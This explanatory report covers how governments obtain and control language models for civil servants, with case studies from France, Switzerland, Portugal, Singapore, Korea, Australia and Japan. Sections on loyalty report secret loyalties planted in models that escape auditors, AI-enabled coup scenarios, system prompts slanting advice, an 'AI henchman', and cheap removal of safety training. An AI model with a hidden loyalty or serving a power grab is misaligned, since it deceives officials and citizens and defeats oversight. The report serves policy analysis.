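# Government-run open-weight AI models in the civil service and who controls their loyalties

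## What a government controls when it holds a model's weights

A government-run language model is an AI system that a public body operates on servers under its own control and offers to civil servants for drafting, summarising, advising and sorting cases. The state may have trained the model itself, licensed it from a company or downloaded it for free. France, for instance, moved its officials from a state-built service called Albert to an assistant based on models from the French company Mistral. One motive is confidentiality, since requests don't have to leave the government's network. Another is political, because a model that thousands of officials consult every day affects which options reach a minister and how refusal letters are worded. A government may not want a private company or a foreign state to influence either.

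A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whether running the model domestically keeps outsiders from controlling it depends on what a government controls when it holds the weights.

### How a model comes to answer as it does

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pre-training is a base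 model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training makes the base model usable. The developer trains it further on chosen examples of good work, then rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve and penalises the rest. At this stage the developer decides which requests the model will refuse, how it will frame disputed subjects, and whose instructions it will follow when instructions conflict. Some developers write these decisions down in a model specification, which some of them call a constitution. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the chain of command in OpenAI's version: the model should obey the platform first, then the developer who builds a product on it, then the user. The resulting preferences, refusals and framings are the developer's values. They are stored in the same numbers as the model's grammar and facts, so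 nobody can open the file and delete one of them.

A later owner can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This can cost very little compared with the original training. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which under $200 of computing was enough to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made by Meta.

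Running the finished model is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Suppose a caseworker pastes in an appeal against a refused building permit and asks for a summary. Software first attaches a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that these instructions generally take priority over what the user types. A document search may add passages from the ministry's files. The model then generates its reply fragment by fragment, a filter may block part of it, and a log may keep a copy of the exchange. All of these steps can happen without the caseworker seeing them. Everything between the caseworker and the answer, from the interface down to the servers, is called the stack. The public body with the authority and the access to change it is the stack administrator.

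The new owner of a finished model can rewrite the system prompt in a minute and fine-tune the weights in a few days, but pre-training is already over, and someone else chose the data for it.

### Four ways to have a model

Governments can obtain a model in four main ways, and each gives outsiders different powers. The last two rows of the table assume self-hosting, which means the government runs the model on servers it operates itself.

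| Arrangement | Who can read requests | Who can change behaviour | Who can withdraw the model | Who can inspect the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's online service | The vendor, and the government's administrators if requests pass through their interface | The vendor, by updating the model; the government, through the system prompt and any fine-tuning the vendor offers | The vendor | The vendor |
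| Licensed private weights on dedicated servers | Whoever operates the servers: the government, a hosting company or the vendor | The government, as far as the licence and its access to the files allow; the vendor, through new versions | The vendor, by ending the licence | The vendor, unless the contract opens the data |
| Downloaded open weights | The stack administrator | The stack administrator | The government alone | Usually only the developer |
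| Model trained at home | The stack administrator | The government, at every stage | The government alone | The government |

Toh and Jain give the fullest account of the difference between the first and third rows. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit it, investigate odd activity, cut a customer off, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain consider this dangerous because nobody can step in against a malicious user, and they want the most capable models kept off public download sites. A ministry that distrusts its supplier gains freedom from that control, but it also gives up the supplier's repairs. A host can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, whereas those who build on open weights inherit the flaws and may never install the corrections.

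The licensed arrangement is harder to classify. The same report's scale of access runs from models that no outsider may use, through hosted services, to models with fully open data and code, but it has no step for proprietary weights held on a customer's machines. If the government operates those machines, the vendor can end the licence and sue, but it can't switch the model off unless the software depends on a connection to the vendor. If the vendor's engineers operate them, the arrangement is close to an online service that runs on the government's machines. Licences can restrict the use of open weights too, as Meta's does for its Llama models.

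Custody helps least with training data. Most developers who publish weights don't publish the data or the training code, so a government can alter such a model freely and still not know what went into it. The BigScience project's BLOOM model is one exception, since anyone can download its data and code. Training a model domestically solves the problem only if the training starts from scratch. A fine-tuned copy of a foreign base model belongs in the third row, even if it is called a national model. Even a government that holds all the data can't read trillions of examples, so in practice it has to inspect them by searching and sampling.

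### Whose side a model is on

These powers matter because they affect whom the model serves. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an AI system is loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts the user first. That definition was written with consumer assistants such as Siri and Alexa in mind. A caseworker in the civil service acts for the state, under instructions and the law, so an assistant that put the caseworker's own interests first would be a liability.

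A wider definition fits administration better: a model is loyal to whichever party's interests or instructions its behaviour favours when they conflict with another party's. This definition doesn't require the model to have feelings or intentions. It is limited to conflicts because when the parties agree, the model's behaviour doesn't show whom it favours. If a ministry asks which cloud supplier to choose and the model recommends its own developer, the recommendation is strong evidence of loyalty to the developer if the developer's offer is the worst, but no evidence if it is the best.

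Fiduciary law, which governs people such as trustees who hold power on another's behalf, raises a serious objection to defining loyalty by behaviour. In that law, loyalty concerns the conditions under which someone exercises control. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies this to developers: a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if no harm follows, and correcting the system's outputs does not remove the conflict. A ministry's model could pass every test of even-handedness while an official with a stake in its answers can still rewrite the system prompt. The model's good behaviour is evidence about the current model, but not much evidence about the people who can change it. Both need examining, and the discussion is clearer if "loyalty" refers to the model's behaviour and "control" refers to who can change the model and under what conditions.

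An administrative model might favour any of four parties. One is its developer. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, describes how slight the bias could be. When an official asks for policy options, one has to appear first, and offices that use the same few models will all see the same one first. Another party is a foreign state, which could act through a company under its jurisdiction or by tampering with the training.

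The officials who run the model are the third party. *AI Agents and the Law* describes the commercial version of the problem, in which a shopping assistant has hidden instructions to favour certain sellers even when a lower price is available. A ministry could similarly use the system prompt to instruct an assistant to play down criticism of the ministry.

The fourth party is the law, which can conflict with the interests of any of the others. *Law-Following AI* (2025) describes a loyal AI agent as one that consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to the principal's instructions, and distinguishes two types. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when doing so serves its principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. The article is about agents as competent as human experts, but the distinction already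 applies to a drafting assistant told to write an official refusal that has no legal basis. It matters more in government than in business, because legal immunities often shield the state and people acting for it from liability for illegal acts.

### Open and secret loyalties

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, distinguishes AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader from AI with a secret loyalty. In one of its scenarios of open loyalty, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch, demands that it put presidential directives first with only minimal legal checks, and replaces staff with it despite protests and resignations. The danger is that replacing staff removes a constraint on the president. Davidson explains in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a leader who wants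 to grab power has to bring many people along, and some of them will balk, whereas AI could follow the head of state's instructions.

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution while it works for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, but it also lists government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. An executive whose AI engineers are openly loyal and obey every order can also tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which a government may then buy.

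The report, published in April 2025, is about coups and AI far more advanced than what existed then. It judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system undetected would be very difficult. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a later research paper, reports that small demonstrations in open-weight models can already escape auditors who can only question the model. The paper also explains why the distinction between open and concealed loyalties is useful for systems far less powerful than robot armies. Public scrutiny, markets and regulation can deal with a loyalty written into a model specification, but a concealed one must first be found by technical means.

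Some cases fit neither description. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, counts a loyalty as secret only if someone caused it on purpose and operators, auditors and users don't know of it. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under that definition, although under the behavioural one it plainly leaned towards its owner. Ordinary developer values are a similar case. A model may describe a strike or a tax in particular terms because those terms seemed natural to its trainers, who had no plan to help anybody.

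If models are to put the law above every leader as a remedy for open loyalty, someone still has to decide what the law means when authorities disagree. Forethought's report finds problems with each option. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those writers gain a power that no one can check by reading the text. If it predicts how a committee would rule, the committee gains that power. If it interprets the text unaided, it may act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. As a fallback, the report proposes testing models and their rules against as many difficult cases as possible before deployment.

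### Two rival answers

As the table shows, a government that runs downloaded weights on its own servers prevents the developer from seeing its requests and from altering or withdrawing its copy. But the developer may still have influence through whatever was in the weights when they were downloaded. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) makes a related point about rules that keep data inside a country, which still let foreign cloud services and pre-trained models shape how a system works. The paper treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, modelled as a weighted sum of four capacities (data, computing, control over models, and fit with local norms). Control over models rises with what a state spends on it, plus a term that multiplies data by computing and so vanishes if either is close to zero. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it illustrates why weights alone may give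 a government less independence than they seem to.

The rival view is that holding the weights only changes who can influence the model. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that a government has strong reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign power, but little reason to check whether it favours the government of the day. Its commentary concerns American agencies that use commercial models, where the executive would have to put pressure on the companies through contracts, export licences and antitrust cases. A government that runs its own models does not need that leverage, because its staff can edit the system prompt themselves.

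The two views predict different things. If holding the weights removes outside influence, a downloaded model that the government has retrained should answer questions about its developer's products or home country the same way it answers those questions about anyone else's. If holding the weights merely transfers influence to whoever administers the system, the model's answers should follow that office's wishes, and few people outside the office should be able to tell. Both predictions could be true, and the remaining disagreement would then be over whether it is better for officials to have this influence than the developer. Officials answer to national courts and voters, while a foreign company mostly does not. But courts and voters can act only on what they can see, and the office they would be checking controls the logs and the system prompt.

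## France's move from Albert to a Mistral-based assistant

France's central administration began its work on language models by downloading open-weight models and fine-tuning them itself. About three years later, it offered roughly a million officials an assistant that, by all public signs, runs on proprietary models from Mistral. DINUM, the state's small interministerial digital directorate, builds shared systems for the ministries and has led most of this work. Its director, Stéphanie Schaer, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that it had 250 staff and a budget of about €55 million, according to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026).

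### Small open models, retrained by the state

DINUM opened an incubator for AI projects, ALLiaNCE, in the summer of 2023. That December, two ministers attended one of its meetings to review the first results of generative AI in public services, according to the Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques' *L’État s’engage pour rendre l’action publique plus simple, plus efficace* (2023). French administrations published the models they made in this period on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name AgentPublic. In May 2025 the page listed four current models, all fine-tuned from open-weight models made by others.

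The tax directorate's LLaMandement, which comes in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights, is a retrained Llama 2, a model that Meta released for download in 2023. It summarises the amendments that members of parliament propose to bills. A budget bill can have thousands of amendments, and an official who reads the summary may never read the amendment itself, so even this narrow task gives a model some influence over what a minister hears.

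The other two were DINUM's chat models, which carried the name Albert. Albert Light also started from Llama 2. DINUM built Guillaume Tell from OpenHermes 2.5, a version of Mistral 7B that an independent developer had fine-tuned, largely on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. So before the French state did any training, the model already reflected choices made by Mistral, the developer and, indirectly, OpenAI.

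Mistral published Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute a work. Meta's licence for Llama 2 permits nearly as much to everyone except its very largest competitors, but it forbids a list of uses. Both models were downloaded open weights, the third row of the earlier table, so neither company could read the requests or recall the files. An American company had chosen LLaMandement's pre-training data, but Meta's nationality did not affect who could switch the model off.

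In 2024 the government tested Albert in France Services, a network of local offices where advisers help people with matters such as benefits and taxes. Albert was meant to help advisers find and draft answers from official documentation. The trial did not lead to a national service.

By June 2025 the government was presenting Albert in another form. Its reply to a member of parliament, in the Assemblée nationale's *Développement de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique*, described Albert API, an interface that lets a ministry's own software send text to a language model and get a result back. The reply listed translation, document summaries, chatbots and help with programming as uses. The operator of such an interface can replace the model behind it without changing the ministries' applications. The state therefore depends less on any one developer, though every connected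 ministry becomes more dependent on DINUM.

Albert API served open models, so it also belongs in the third row. Its hosting was still unfinished. The government wrote that expansion would require shared servers that meet SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's standard for cloud services, which includes protection from non-European law.

### Why buy a model at all

The move was partly about money, because DINUM can afford to adapt models but not to train a leading one. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a report by government inspectorates, puts DINUM's commitments to AI at €8.7 million for 2023 to 2025 and those of the ministries at €26.2 million. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that his company would spend €1 billion on research and development that year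 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026), more than 300 times DINUM's average yearly AI commitments.

This doesn't explain why DINUM chose proprietary weights, because it could have kept downloading newer open models without paying for a licence. The inspectorates describe two pressures towards a single general tool. Ministries were building separate assistants for the same everyday tasks, under names such as GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG, and officials were using commercial chatbots without permission. Their figure of up to 40% for unauthorised use comes from a study of local authority staff, so it is weak evidence about ministries, but the inspectorates were worried enough to make a secure general-purpose tool for every public official their first proposal. The tool had to be good to draw people away from ChatGPT, and a company's best commercial model may have looked like the safer choice.

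Purchasing policy was moving the same way. Schaer told the Assemblée nationale that a prime minister's circular of 5 February 2026 gives priority to existing products and shared open-source software, with custom development as a last resort. The circular can't have caused the agreement with Mistral, which came three months earlier. There was also an industrial motive, at least for Mistral. Mensch urged the same inquiry to concentrate public demand on European AI companies so that the revenue would pay for research in Europe.

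### The agreement of November 2025

The most detailed public account of the terms is the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion*, a contract between the finance ministry and DINUM signed on 13 November 2025. It allowed DINUM to spend up to €129,849 of the ministry's money on the experiment. It describes a partnership between DINUM and Mistral to test the company's proprietary models in the state's digital products until June 2026. The models were to run on dedicated SecNumCloud infrastructure with Outscale, a cloud company owned by the French software group Dassault Systèmes. DINUM agreed to provide a chat assistant before the end of 2025, using "Mistral Medium V3" or a later version. One stated aim was to collect evidence for purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

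Outscale offers Mistral Medium on SecNumCloud servers to French businesses and institutions generally, not only to the state, according to Deun's company announcement, *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium*. The state's version differed in having dedicated infrastructure.

The trial opened in December. DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), the official evaluation by the directorate for public-sector reform, reports that it had 10,000 licences and an end date of June 2026. OECD's *The Interministerial AI Assistant* (2026) counts eight participating ministries, but Carbon's critical opinion piece, *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (2026), names six. DINUM's *L'Assistant* reports that users sent more than half a million messages in the first six months, or about eight per licence each month. Three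 quarters of the testers surveyed found the tool useful for their work, but 57% thought other AI systems met their needs better.

Mistral had hoped the civil service would use its own chatbot, Le Chat. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes the partnership as a step towards giving Le Chat to all 5.7 million public servants in France. DINUM instead put its own interface in front of Mistral's model and began connecting it to the state's office software. As a result, DINUM controls the system prompt, the document search and the logs, which Mistral would have controlled with Le Chat. By contrast, *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), a presentation by Amue, the agency that provides shared software to universities, offers them both Le Chat and direct access to Mistral Medium 3.1 during a trial in 2026.

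### Sovereign without open weights

The earlier Albert models were built on open weights. Their successor, which the government called a sovereign assistant, ran on a proprietary commercial model whose weights the state neither owned nor had downloaded.

The official definition of digital sovereignty allows this. Schaer told the Assemblée nationale that the February circular defines it as a nation's capacity to act autonomously in strategic areas by controlling its dependence on non-European actors, from hardware to software. In practice, DINUM looks for immunity from foreign laws with extraterritorial reach, which SecNumCloud hosting is meant to provide, and the ability to replace any component, so that the state isn't stuck with a monopolist or a supplier that goes bankrupt. A proprietary French model on French servers meets the first requirement, and it can meet the second if another model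 could replace it at reasonable cost.

DINUM set a stricter standard for its messaging service, Tchap, and its video-conferencing service, Visio. Both use open-source software, which the state can read and change, and Schaer told the inquiry that shared open-source code gives the state mastery of the code and the ability to operate it independently. For AI, she described a "solid partnership" with Outscale and Mistral, and the model that drafts officials' letters remains a company's property.

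Open weights and a domestic supplier protect the state against different failures. Llama 2 comes from an American company, but a copy on a French server keeps working whatever Meta later decides. Mistral Medium comes from a company under French law, but the state can use it only as long as its contract lasts. Using a French supplier on French servers is a reasonable choice if the main concern is a foreign government cutting off the service, but giving up open weights was a step backwards if the concern is dependence on any supplier.

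### The general rollout

On 16 June 2026 the government opened the Assistant to state officials in general, about a million people according to Boursorama's *l'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026). DINUM offers the Assistant to officials of the central state and of the bodies it supervises, so Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu's phrase "all public agents", reported in Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026), is too broad. The million officials are less than a fifth of France's public servants, who number 5.7 million according to Mistral. Most of the rest work for local authorities and hospitals.

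Lecornu said the move was meant to avoid dependence on tools developed by foreign powers and to protect the state's data. The wider government plan, "Notre IA" ("Our AI"), also aimed to break dependence on the big technology companies, according to Clubic's *L'État dévoile comment il compte utiliser l'IA pour simplifier tous vos courriers* (2026). Alongside the rollout, the state forbids its officials to use systems such as ChatGPT and requires a French model instead, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), an interview with David Amiel, the minister for public accounts. In his preface to DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), Amiel writes that the state's AI must not standardise the service citizens receive.

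These reasons concern access and confidentiality much more than the model's values. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was more direct about values. He told the Assemblée nationale that his company's models have "a certain politics", and that a Europe without its own models would depend on American and Chinese choices and the biases that follow from them. He said Mistral's policy is to follow instructions and keep bias as low as possible, but he did not claim to have solved the problem of bias. He thought editorial questions mattered mainly for consumer chatbots, which are a minor business for Mistral. An assistant for a million officials is similar enough to a consumer chatbot that these questions should matter there too.

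The Assistant's cost is unclear. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* links the Assistant to the €655m that Lecornu announced at the same time, but that money also covers computing capacity, research and support for companies, and the government gave no breakdown. The article also reported that the government had given no timetable, although the rollout began on 16 June.

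Processing the text appears to be cheap. Mensch quoted a price for one of Mistral's models of €1 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) for input and €3 for output. If every message in the trial had used 10,000 tokens, a generous estimate that allows for some long documents, half a million messages would have cost between €5,000 and €15,000. A million officials writing at the same rate would cost roughly €1 million to €3 million a year. The finance ministry alone set aside up to €129,849 for the trial, although that money could also pay for services such as transcription. Dedicated hosting probably costs far more than the tokens, because the state pays for the machines even when nobody is using them. Ministries share that bill because DINUM's own AI budget, Schaer told the inquiry, has stayed at its 2023 level.

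There is little evidence of progress since June. On 10 September two ministers signed a pact with the French software industry to speed up the use of sovereign products and strengthen the state's control over its deployments, according to DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. In late November DINUM's page on the Assistant showed how many officials were entitled to use the tool, but its only usage figures were still those from the trial, and it didn't name the model. There is strong but indirect evidence that the Assistant still uses Mistral: in April Schaer described the shared AI base as resting on Outscale and Mistral, and in June the government required a French model.

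| Stage | Model and maker | Who ran it | Terms | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMandement | Llama 2 (Meta), fine-tuned by the tax directorate | Tax directorate | Meta's licence | Downloaded open weights |
| First Albert models | Mistral 7B (Mistral) and Llama 2 (Meta), fine-tuned by DINUM | DINUM | Apache 2.0 and Meta's licence | Downloaded open weights |
| Albert API | Open models | DINUM | Each model's own licence | Downloaded open weights |
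| Trial, December 2025 to June 2026 | Mistral Medium 3 or later | DINUM, on dedicated servers with Outscale | Proprietary models, test until June 2026 | Licensed private weights on dedicated servers |
| General rollout from June 2026 | A French model, almost certainly Mistral's | DINUM, through the shared AI base | Not public | Probably licensed private weights on dedicated servers |

France did not use the fourth arrangement, a model that the state trains domestically, at any of these stages. Mistral's models are French, but the company controls their training.

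### Who may keep, inspect or change the weights

The published documents don't settle what the state may do with the weights of the model it now uses. The agreement of November 2025 contains no term on examining the weights, retraining them or keeping them after the contract ends. Such terms may be in the separate project agreement to which it refers for detailed requirements, or in DINUM's own contracts with Mistral and Outscale. A customer of proprietary software normally has only the rights that its contract grants. Until the contracts are public, the cautious assumption is that France is allowed to run the model for an agreed period and needs Mistral's consent for anything more.

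Mensch's account of the business fits this reading. He told the inquiry that Mistral either runs models on its own machines and charges by use, or installs its software on a client's infrastructure and charges a licence fee, with services sold in addition. The second is the licensed arrangement in the earlier table, except that in France's case the servers belong to a third party, Outscale. Schaer said the shared base uses graphics cards inside and outside the state, but did not specify which run Mistral's models. If every copy of those models is on Outscale's machines, DINUM may have no copy of its own to keep.

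Without the right to inspect a proprietary model, an auditor can test it only through its answers. With the weights, an auditor can also examine the calculations inside the model and retrain a copy to see which behaviours come out. Without the right to alter the weights, DINUM can change the system prompt but can't fine-tune the model. Mistral sells such retraining, and on its public-sector page it offers to train models on a government's own laws and records and promises the customer full control over the models. Nothing public shows that France has bought this for the Assistant.

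Two months before the rollout, Cunéo and colleagues asked DINUM and the state's purchasing directorate to write standard contract clauses that would let an administration change supplier and stay autonomous. They singled out skills and ownership of data. Clauses covering these would help a ministry keep its files and trained staff if it left Mistral, but would not necessarily let it take the model.

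A second host may soon make leaving Outscale easier. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine : Numspot étend son partenariat avec Mistral AI* (2026) reports that the French cloud company Numspot plans to offer public bodies a SecNumCloud platform with Mistral's models. But Dassault Systèmes, which owns Outscale, also co-founded Numspot, and both hosts would offer Mistral's models.

Mistral has since provided a more substantial way out. On 29 October 2026 it released Large 4, a model that organisations can download and run on their own servers, as Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA* (2026) reports. If the licence suits administrative use, DINUM could replace Mistral Medium with Large 4 behind its existing interface, keep a copy when the contract with Mistral ends, and fine-tune it without asking Mistral. That would return the Assistant to the third row of the table. No public document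 shows that DINUM has done so. The release gives France no new rights over Mistral Medium, but the option to download Large 4 strengthens DINUM's position when it negotiates with Mistral over price or access, even if it never uses the model. Switching would do less to reduce influence through the model's values, because Mistral also chose the training data and post-training for Large 4.

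## How other governments obtain models for their civil servants

France first adapted small open models, then turned to a supplier's proprietary one. Other governments have taken each approach further. Switzerland trained a model from scratch and published its training data, while Japan and Australia give officials commercial models, mostly American, through a government-run interface. So far, the models that large numbers of officials are known to use are not ones that a state could inspect and rebuild. Japan's platform was open to about 100,000 officials by the end of May 2026. There appear to be no public figures on how many officials use the models built in Switzerland, Portugal and Singapore.

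### Training from scratch: Apertus

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, led the work on Apertus with the national supercomputing centre (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The largest version has 70 billion weights. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Switzerland had just opened Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia chips, and researchers wanted to know whether it could train a large model. They also wanted to show that developers could respect the rights of data owners and still produce a useful model. Some of the paper's authors led work on Apertus or on Singapore's SEA-LION, so their account is first-hand but not detached.

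The Swiss team trained Apertus only on public web-crawl data, in fixed versions that others can obtain, and released its code. A ministry that disliked how the model handled a subject could search the training texts, change the selection and, in principle, retrain the model. None of the other cases below allows as much. Apertus isn't entirely Swiss, though, because its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, comes from the French company Mistral.

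Repeating the work would be expensive but feasible. Lu and colleagues list about 15 trillion training tokens and 6 million chip hours on 4,096 chips, or about two months of training. The reported costs of two other models in the same list work out to $2 per chip hour. At that price, Apertus's computing would cost about $12 million. Developers also pay for experiments and failed runs, and the paper cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that total computing is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The total would then be roughly $14 million to $48 million before salaries. Even the lower figure exceeds what France's digital directorate committed to AI over three years. Finding staff may be harder than funding the computing, because few people have trained models at this scale and companies pay them very well.

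Lu and colleagues say that neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires its public bodies to use the national model, and that both countries also use commercial and other open models. Any Swiss ministry could download Apertus and host it, but that doesn't mean the administration uses it daily.

### Amália did not start from scratch

In the summer of 2026, Portugal publicly launched Amália, an open-source model for European Portuguese with 9 billion weights (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). Its developers started with EuroLLM-9B, an existing open model for European languages, and redid the final phase of its pre-training, whereas the larger Apertus was trained from scratch (Simplício, Vinagre et al., 2026, *AMALIA Technical Report*).

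That phase took 80 hours on 256 chips, or about 20,000 chip hours. Apertus, which is nearly eight times larger, needed about 300 times as many. The Portuguese team collected 195 terabytes of raw files from the national web archive, removed Brazilian web addresses, and filtered out duplicates and poor text. This left 5.8 billion tokens, about 5% of the material in this phase. Even this small share helped Amália, which roughly matched models of similar size on most machine-translated tests and beat them on tests written for European Portuguese.

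Post-training used models and data from several foreign developers. Google's Gemma 3 wrote many of the Portuguese example answers, because the team judged it the best open model for the language. DeepSeek's model produced a set of English safety examples, and Alibaba's Qwen supplied preferred solutions in mathematics. According to the report, datasets published by Nvidia make up about 57% of the fine-tuning tokens. Much of this is science and mathematics, where a developer's opinions matter little, but around 24% of the total is Nvidia's general chat data.

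Portugal can at least trace all this, because EuroLLM's makers also released their data and code. An auditor can follow Amália's development back to the beginning, and the state could repeat the Portuguese stages cheaply. The auditor can't examine Gemma's training to learn why Gemma phrased an answer as it did. Publishing the full training recipe lets a government identify which other models shaped its own, but it doesn't remove their influence.

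### SEA-LION's changing foundations

Singapore has tried both methods. Its government funds SEA-LION, a family of models that the national programme AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asian languages. The team trained the first version, released in late 2023, from scratch in sizes of 3 and 7 billion weights. According to Lu and colleagues, it did so because Singapore wanted its own people to learn how to train models and because the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use.

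Both reasons soon weakened. Better models appeared under looser licences, and leading developers trained on far more text than a government team could lawfully collect. From the second version on, AI Singapore took other developers' open models and continued their pre-training on regional text. The third version used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with up to 70 billion weights. The fourth used Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen (*OpenSeal*, 2026) and was smaller because users in the region couldn't afford to run the 70-billion-weight model.

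In September 2026 AI Singapore changed its base model again. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models with 30 and 120 billion weights built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Continued pre-training on 32 chips took five days for the smaller model and eight for the larger. The larger model's score on AI Singapore's own regional test rose from 49.3 to 63.4 over the whole process, a large improvement for a few thousand chip hours plus post-training.

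These changes show that a government can replace the foreign model it builds on while keeping its data, tests and staff. Singapore has moved between American and Chinese base models without starting over, which protects it against a supplier that stops publishing models or tightens its licence. It is less protected against developers' values, since each new base reflects another company's choices. Nemotron is an improvement in one respect, because Nvidia publishes much of its training data, which Google and Alibaba don't do for Gemma and Qwen.

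Some inherited choices are very hard to undo. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing the parts of the network that read and produce tokens. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, that tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous one, so a Tamil document takes up about five times as much of the model's context window and costs more to process. According to the report, more training data can't fully make up for this. In post-training, a stronger "teacher" model scored SEA-LION's answers token by token, and SEA-LION learned to choose as the teacher would, so an auditor would need to know about the teacher as well as the base model.

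SkillsFuture Singapore, the state agency for adult training, uses a purchased model and a system that searches the agency's own files to analyse 30,000 customer cases each quarter. This is the clearest example of administrative use that Lu and colleagues give for Singapore.

### What counts as a domestic model

South Korea has had a public dispute over when a model counts as domestically developed rather than adapted. Its science ministry, which runs a publicly supported contest to build an independent national model, treated training from blank weights as the minimum condition. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the internet company Naver. Naver's entry used a vision encoder, which converts images into a form a language model can process, with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver replied that the encoder was replaceable and that it had developed the core of the model itself.

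Another contestant, Upstage, was accused of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage opened its training logs and intermediate versions to inspection, and its accuser apologised. Inspecting such records is a better test of a model's origin than the company's nationality. A developer that trained the weights has these records, and a government can ask to see them before buying.

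Apertus would pass the Korean standard, while Amália and every SEA-LION since the second version would fail. But the standard measures how independently a model was made, not its loyalty, since a domestic company can train a model from scratch and still make it favour the company.

### Platforms that offer many models

Australia and Japan have put more effort into the interface than into the model weights. Australia's Department of Finance runs a service called GovAI, which includes a brokerage that lets an agency's software connect to one government address, which passes each request to an approved model. The department's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing released under freedom of information law, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. In July the government added models from Google, Nvidia and other companies, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google,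 Nvidia and more*.

GovAI Chat, the part for ordinary officials, is still on trial. A first trial with 5,000 places began in April 2026, and a second, planned for up to 20,000, began on 27 July. The number of regular users may be much lower. An earlier briefing, the Department of Finance's *GovAI* (2026), gives more than 22,000 active users, but that figure covers the whole platform, including its training courses, and predates the chat tool. GovAI lists the tasks as drafting emails and briefs, summarising documents, analysing data and interpreting policies. The trial accepts only public information and material at the lowest official classification.

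Gliddon and Pollock (2026) report in *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* that the models run in Australian data centres on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, with system prompts aligned with government policy. The Australian government can therefore steer every model it offers, even though it cannot inspect the proprietary ones. It is also asking suppliers about a possible replacement for GovAI Chat that could serve about 200,000 users.

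Australia's government has earmarked A$166 million for GovAI and its chat tool, with most of it held back until a business case is approved. That is more than twice the upper estimate for Apertus's computing costs, so cost alone doesn't explain why Australia buys models instead of training its own. A training run would not give officials an interface, support or security checks, and the model would soon need replacing.

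Japan's platform, Gennai, is much further along. *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a progress report by the Digital Agency, which built the platform, puts the number of officials with access at about 100,000 on 29 May 2026, with 180,000 planned. The chat function offered three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one of Amazon's Nova. Other applications search past government answers in the Diet (Japan's parliament), research legislation, proofread official documents and answer questions about the travel-expenses system. A slight bias would matter more in a tool that a contractor is now developing to draft ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, find supporting records and check for contradictions.

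The number of people with access again overstates the number of users. According to the Digital Agency (2025), 717 people used Gennai's most popular application over three months when Gennai was available only inside the agency, to about 1,200 people.

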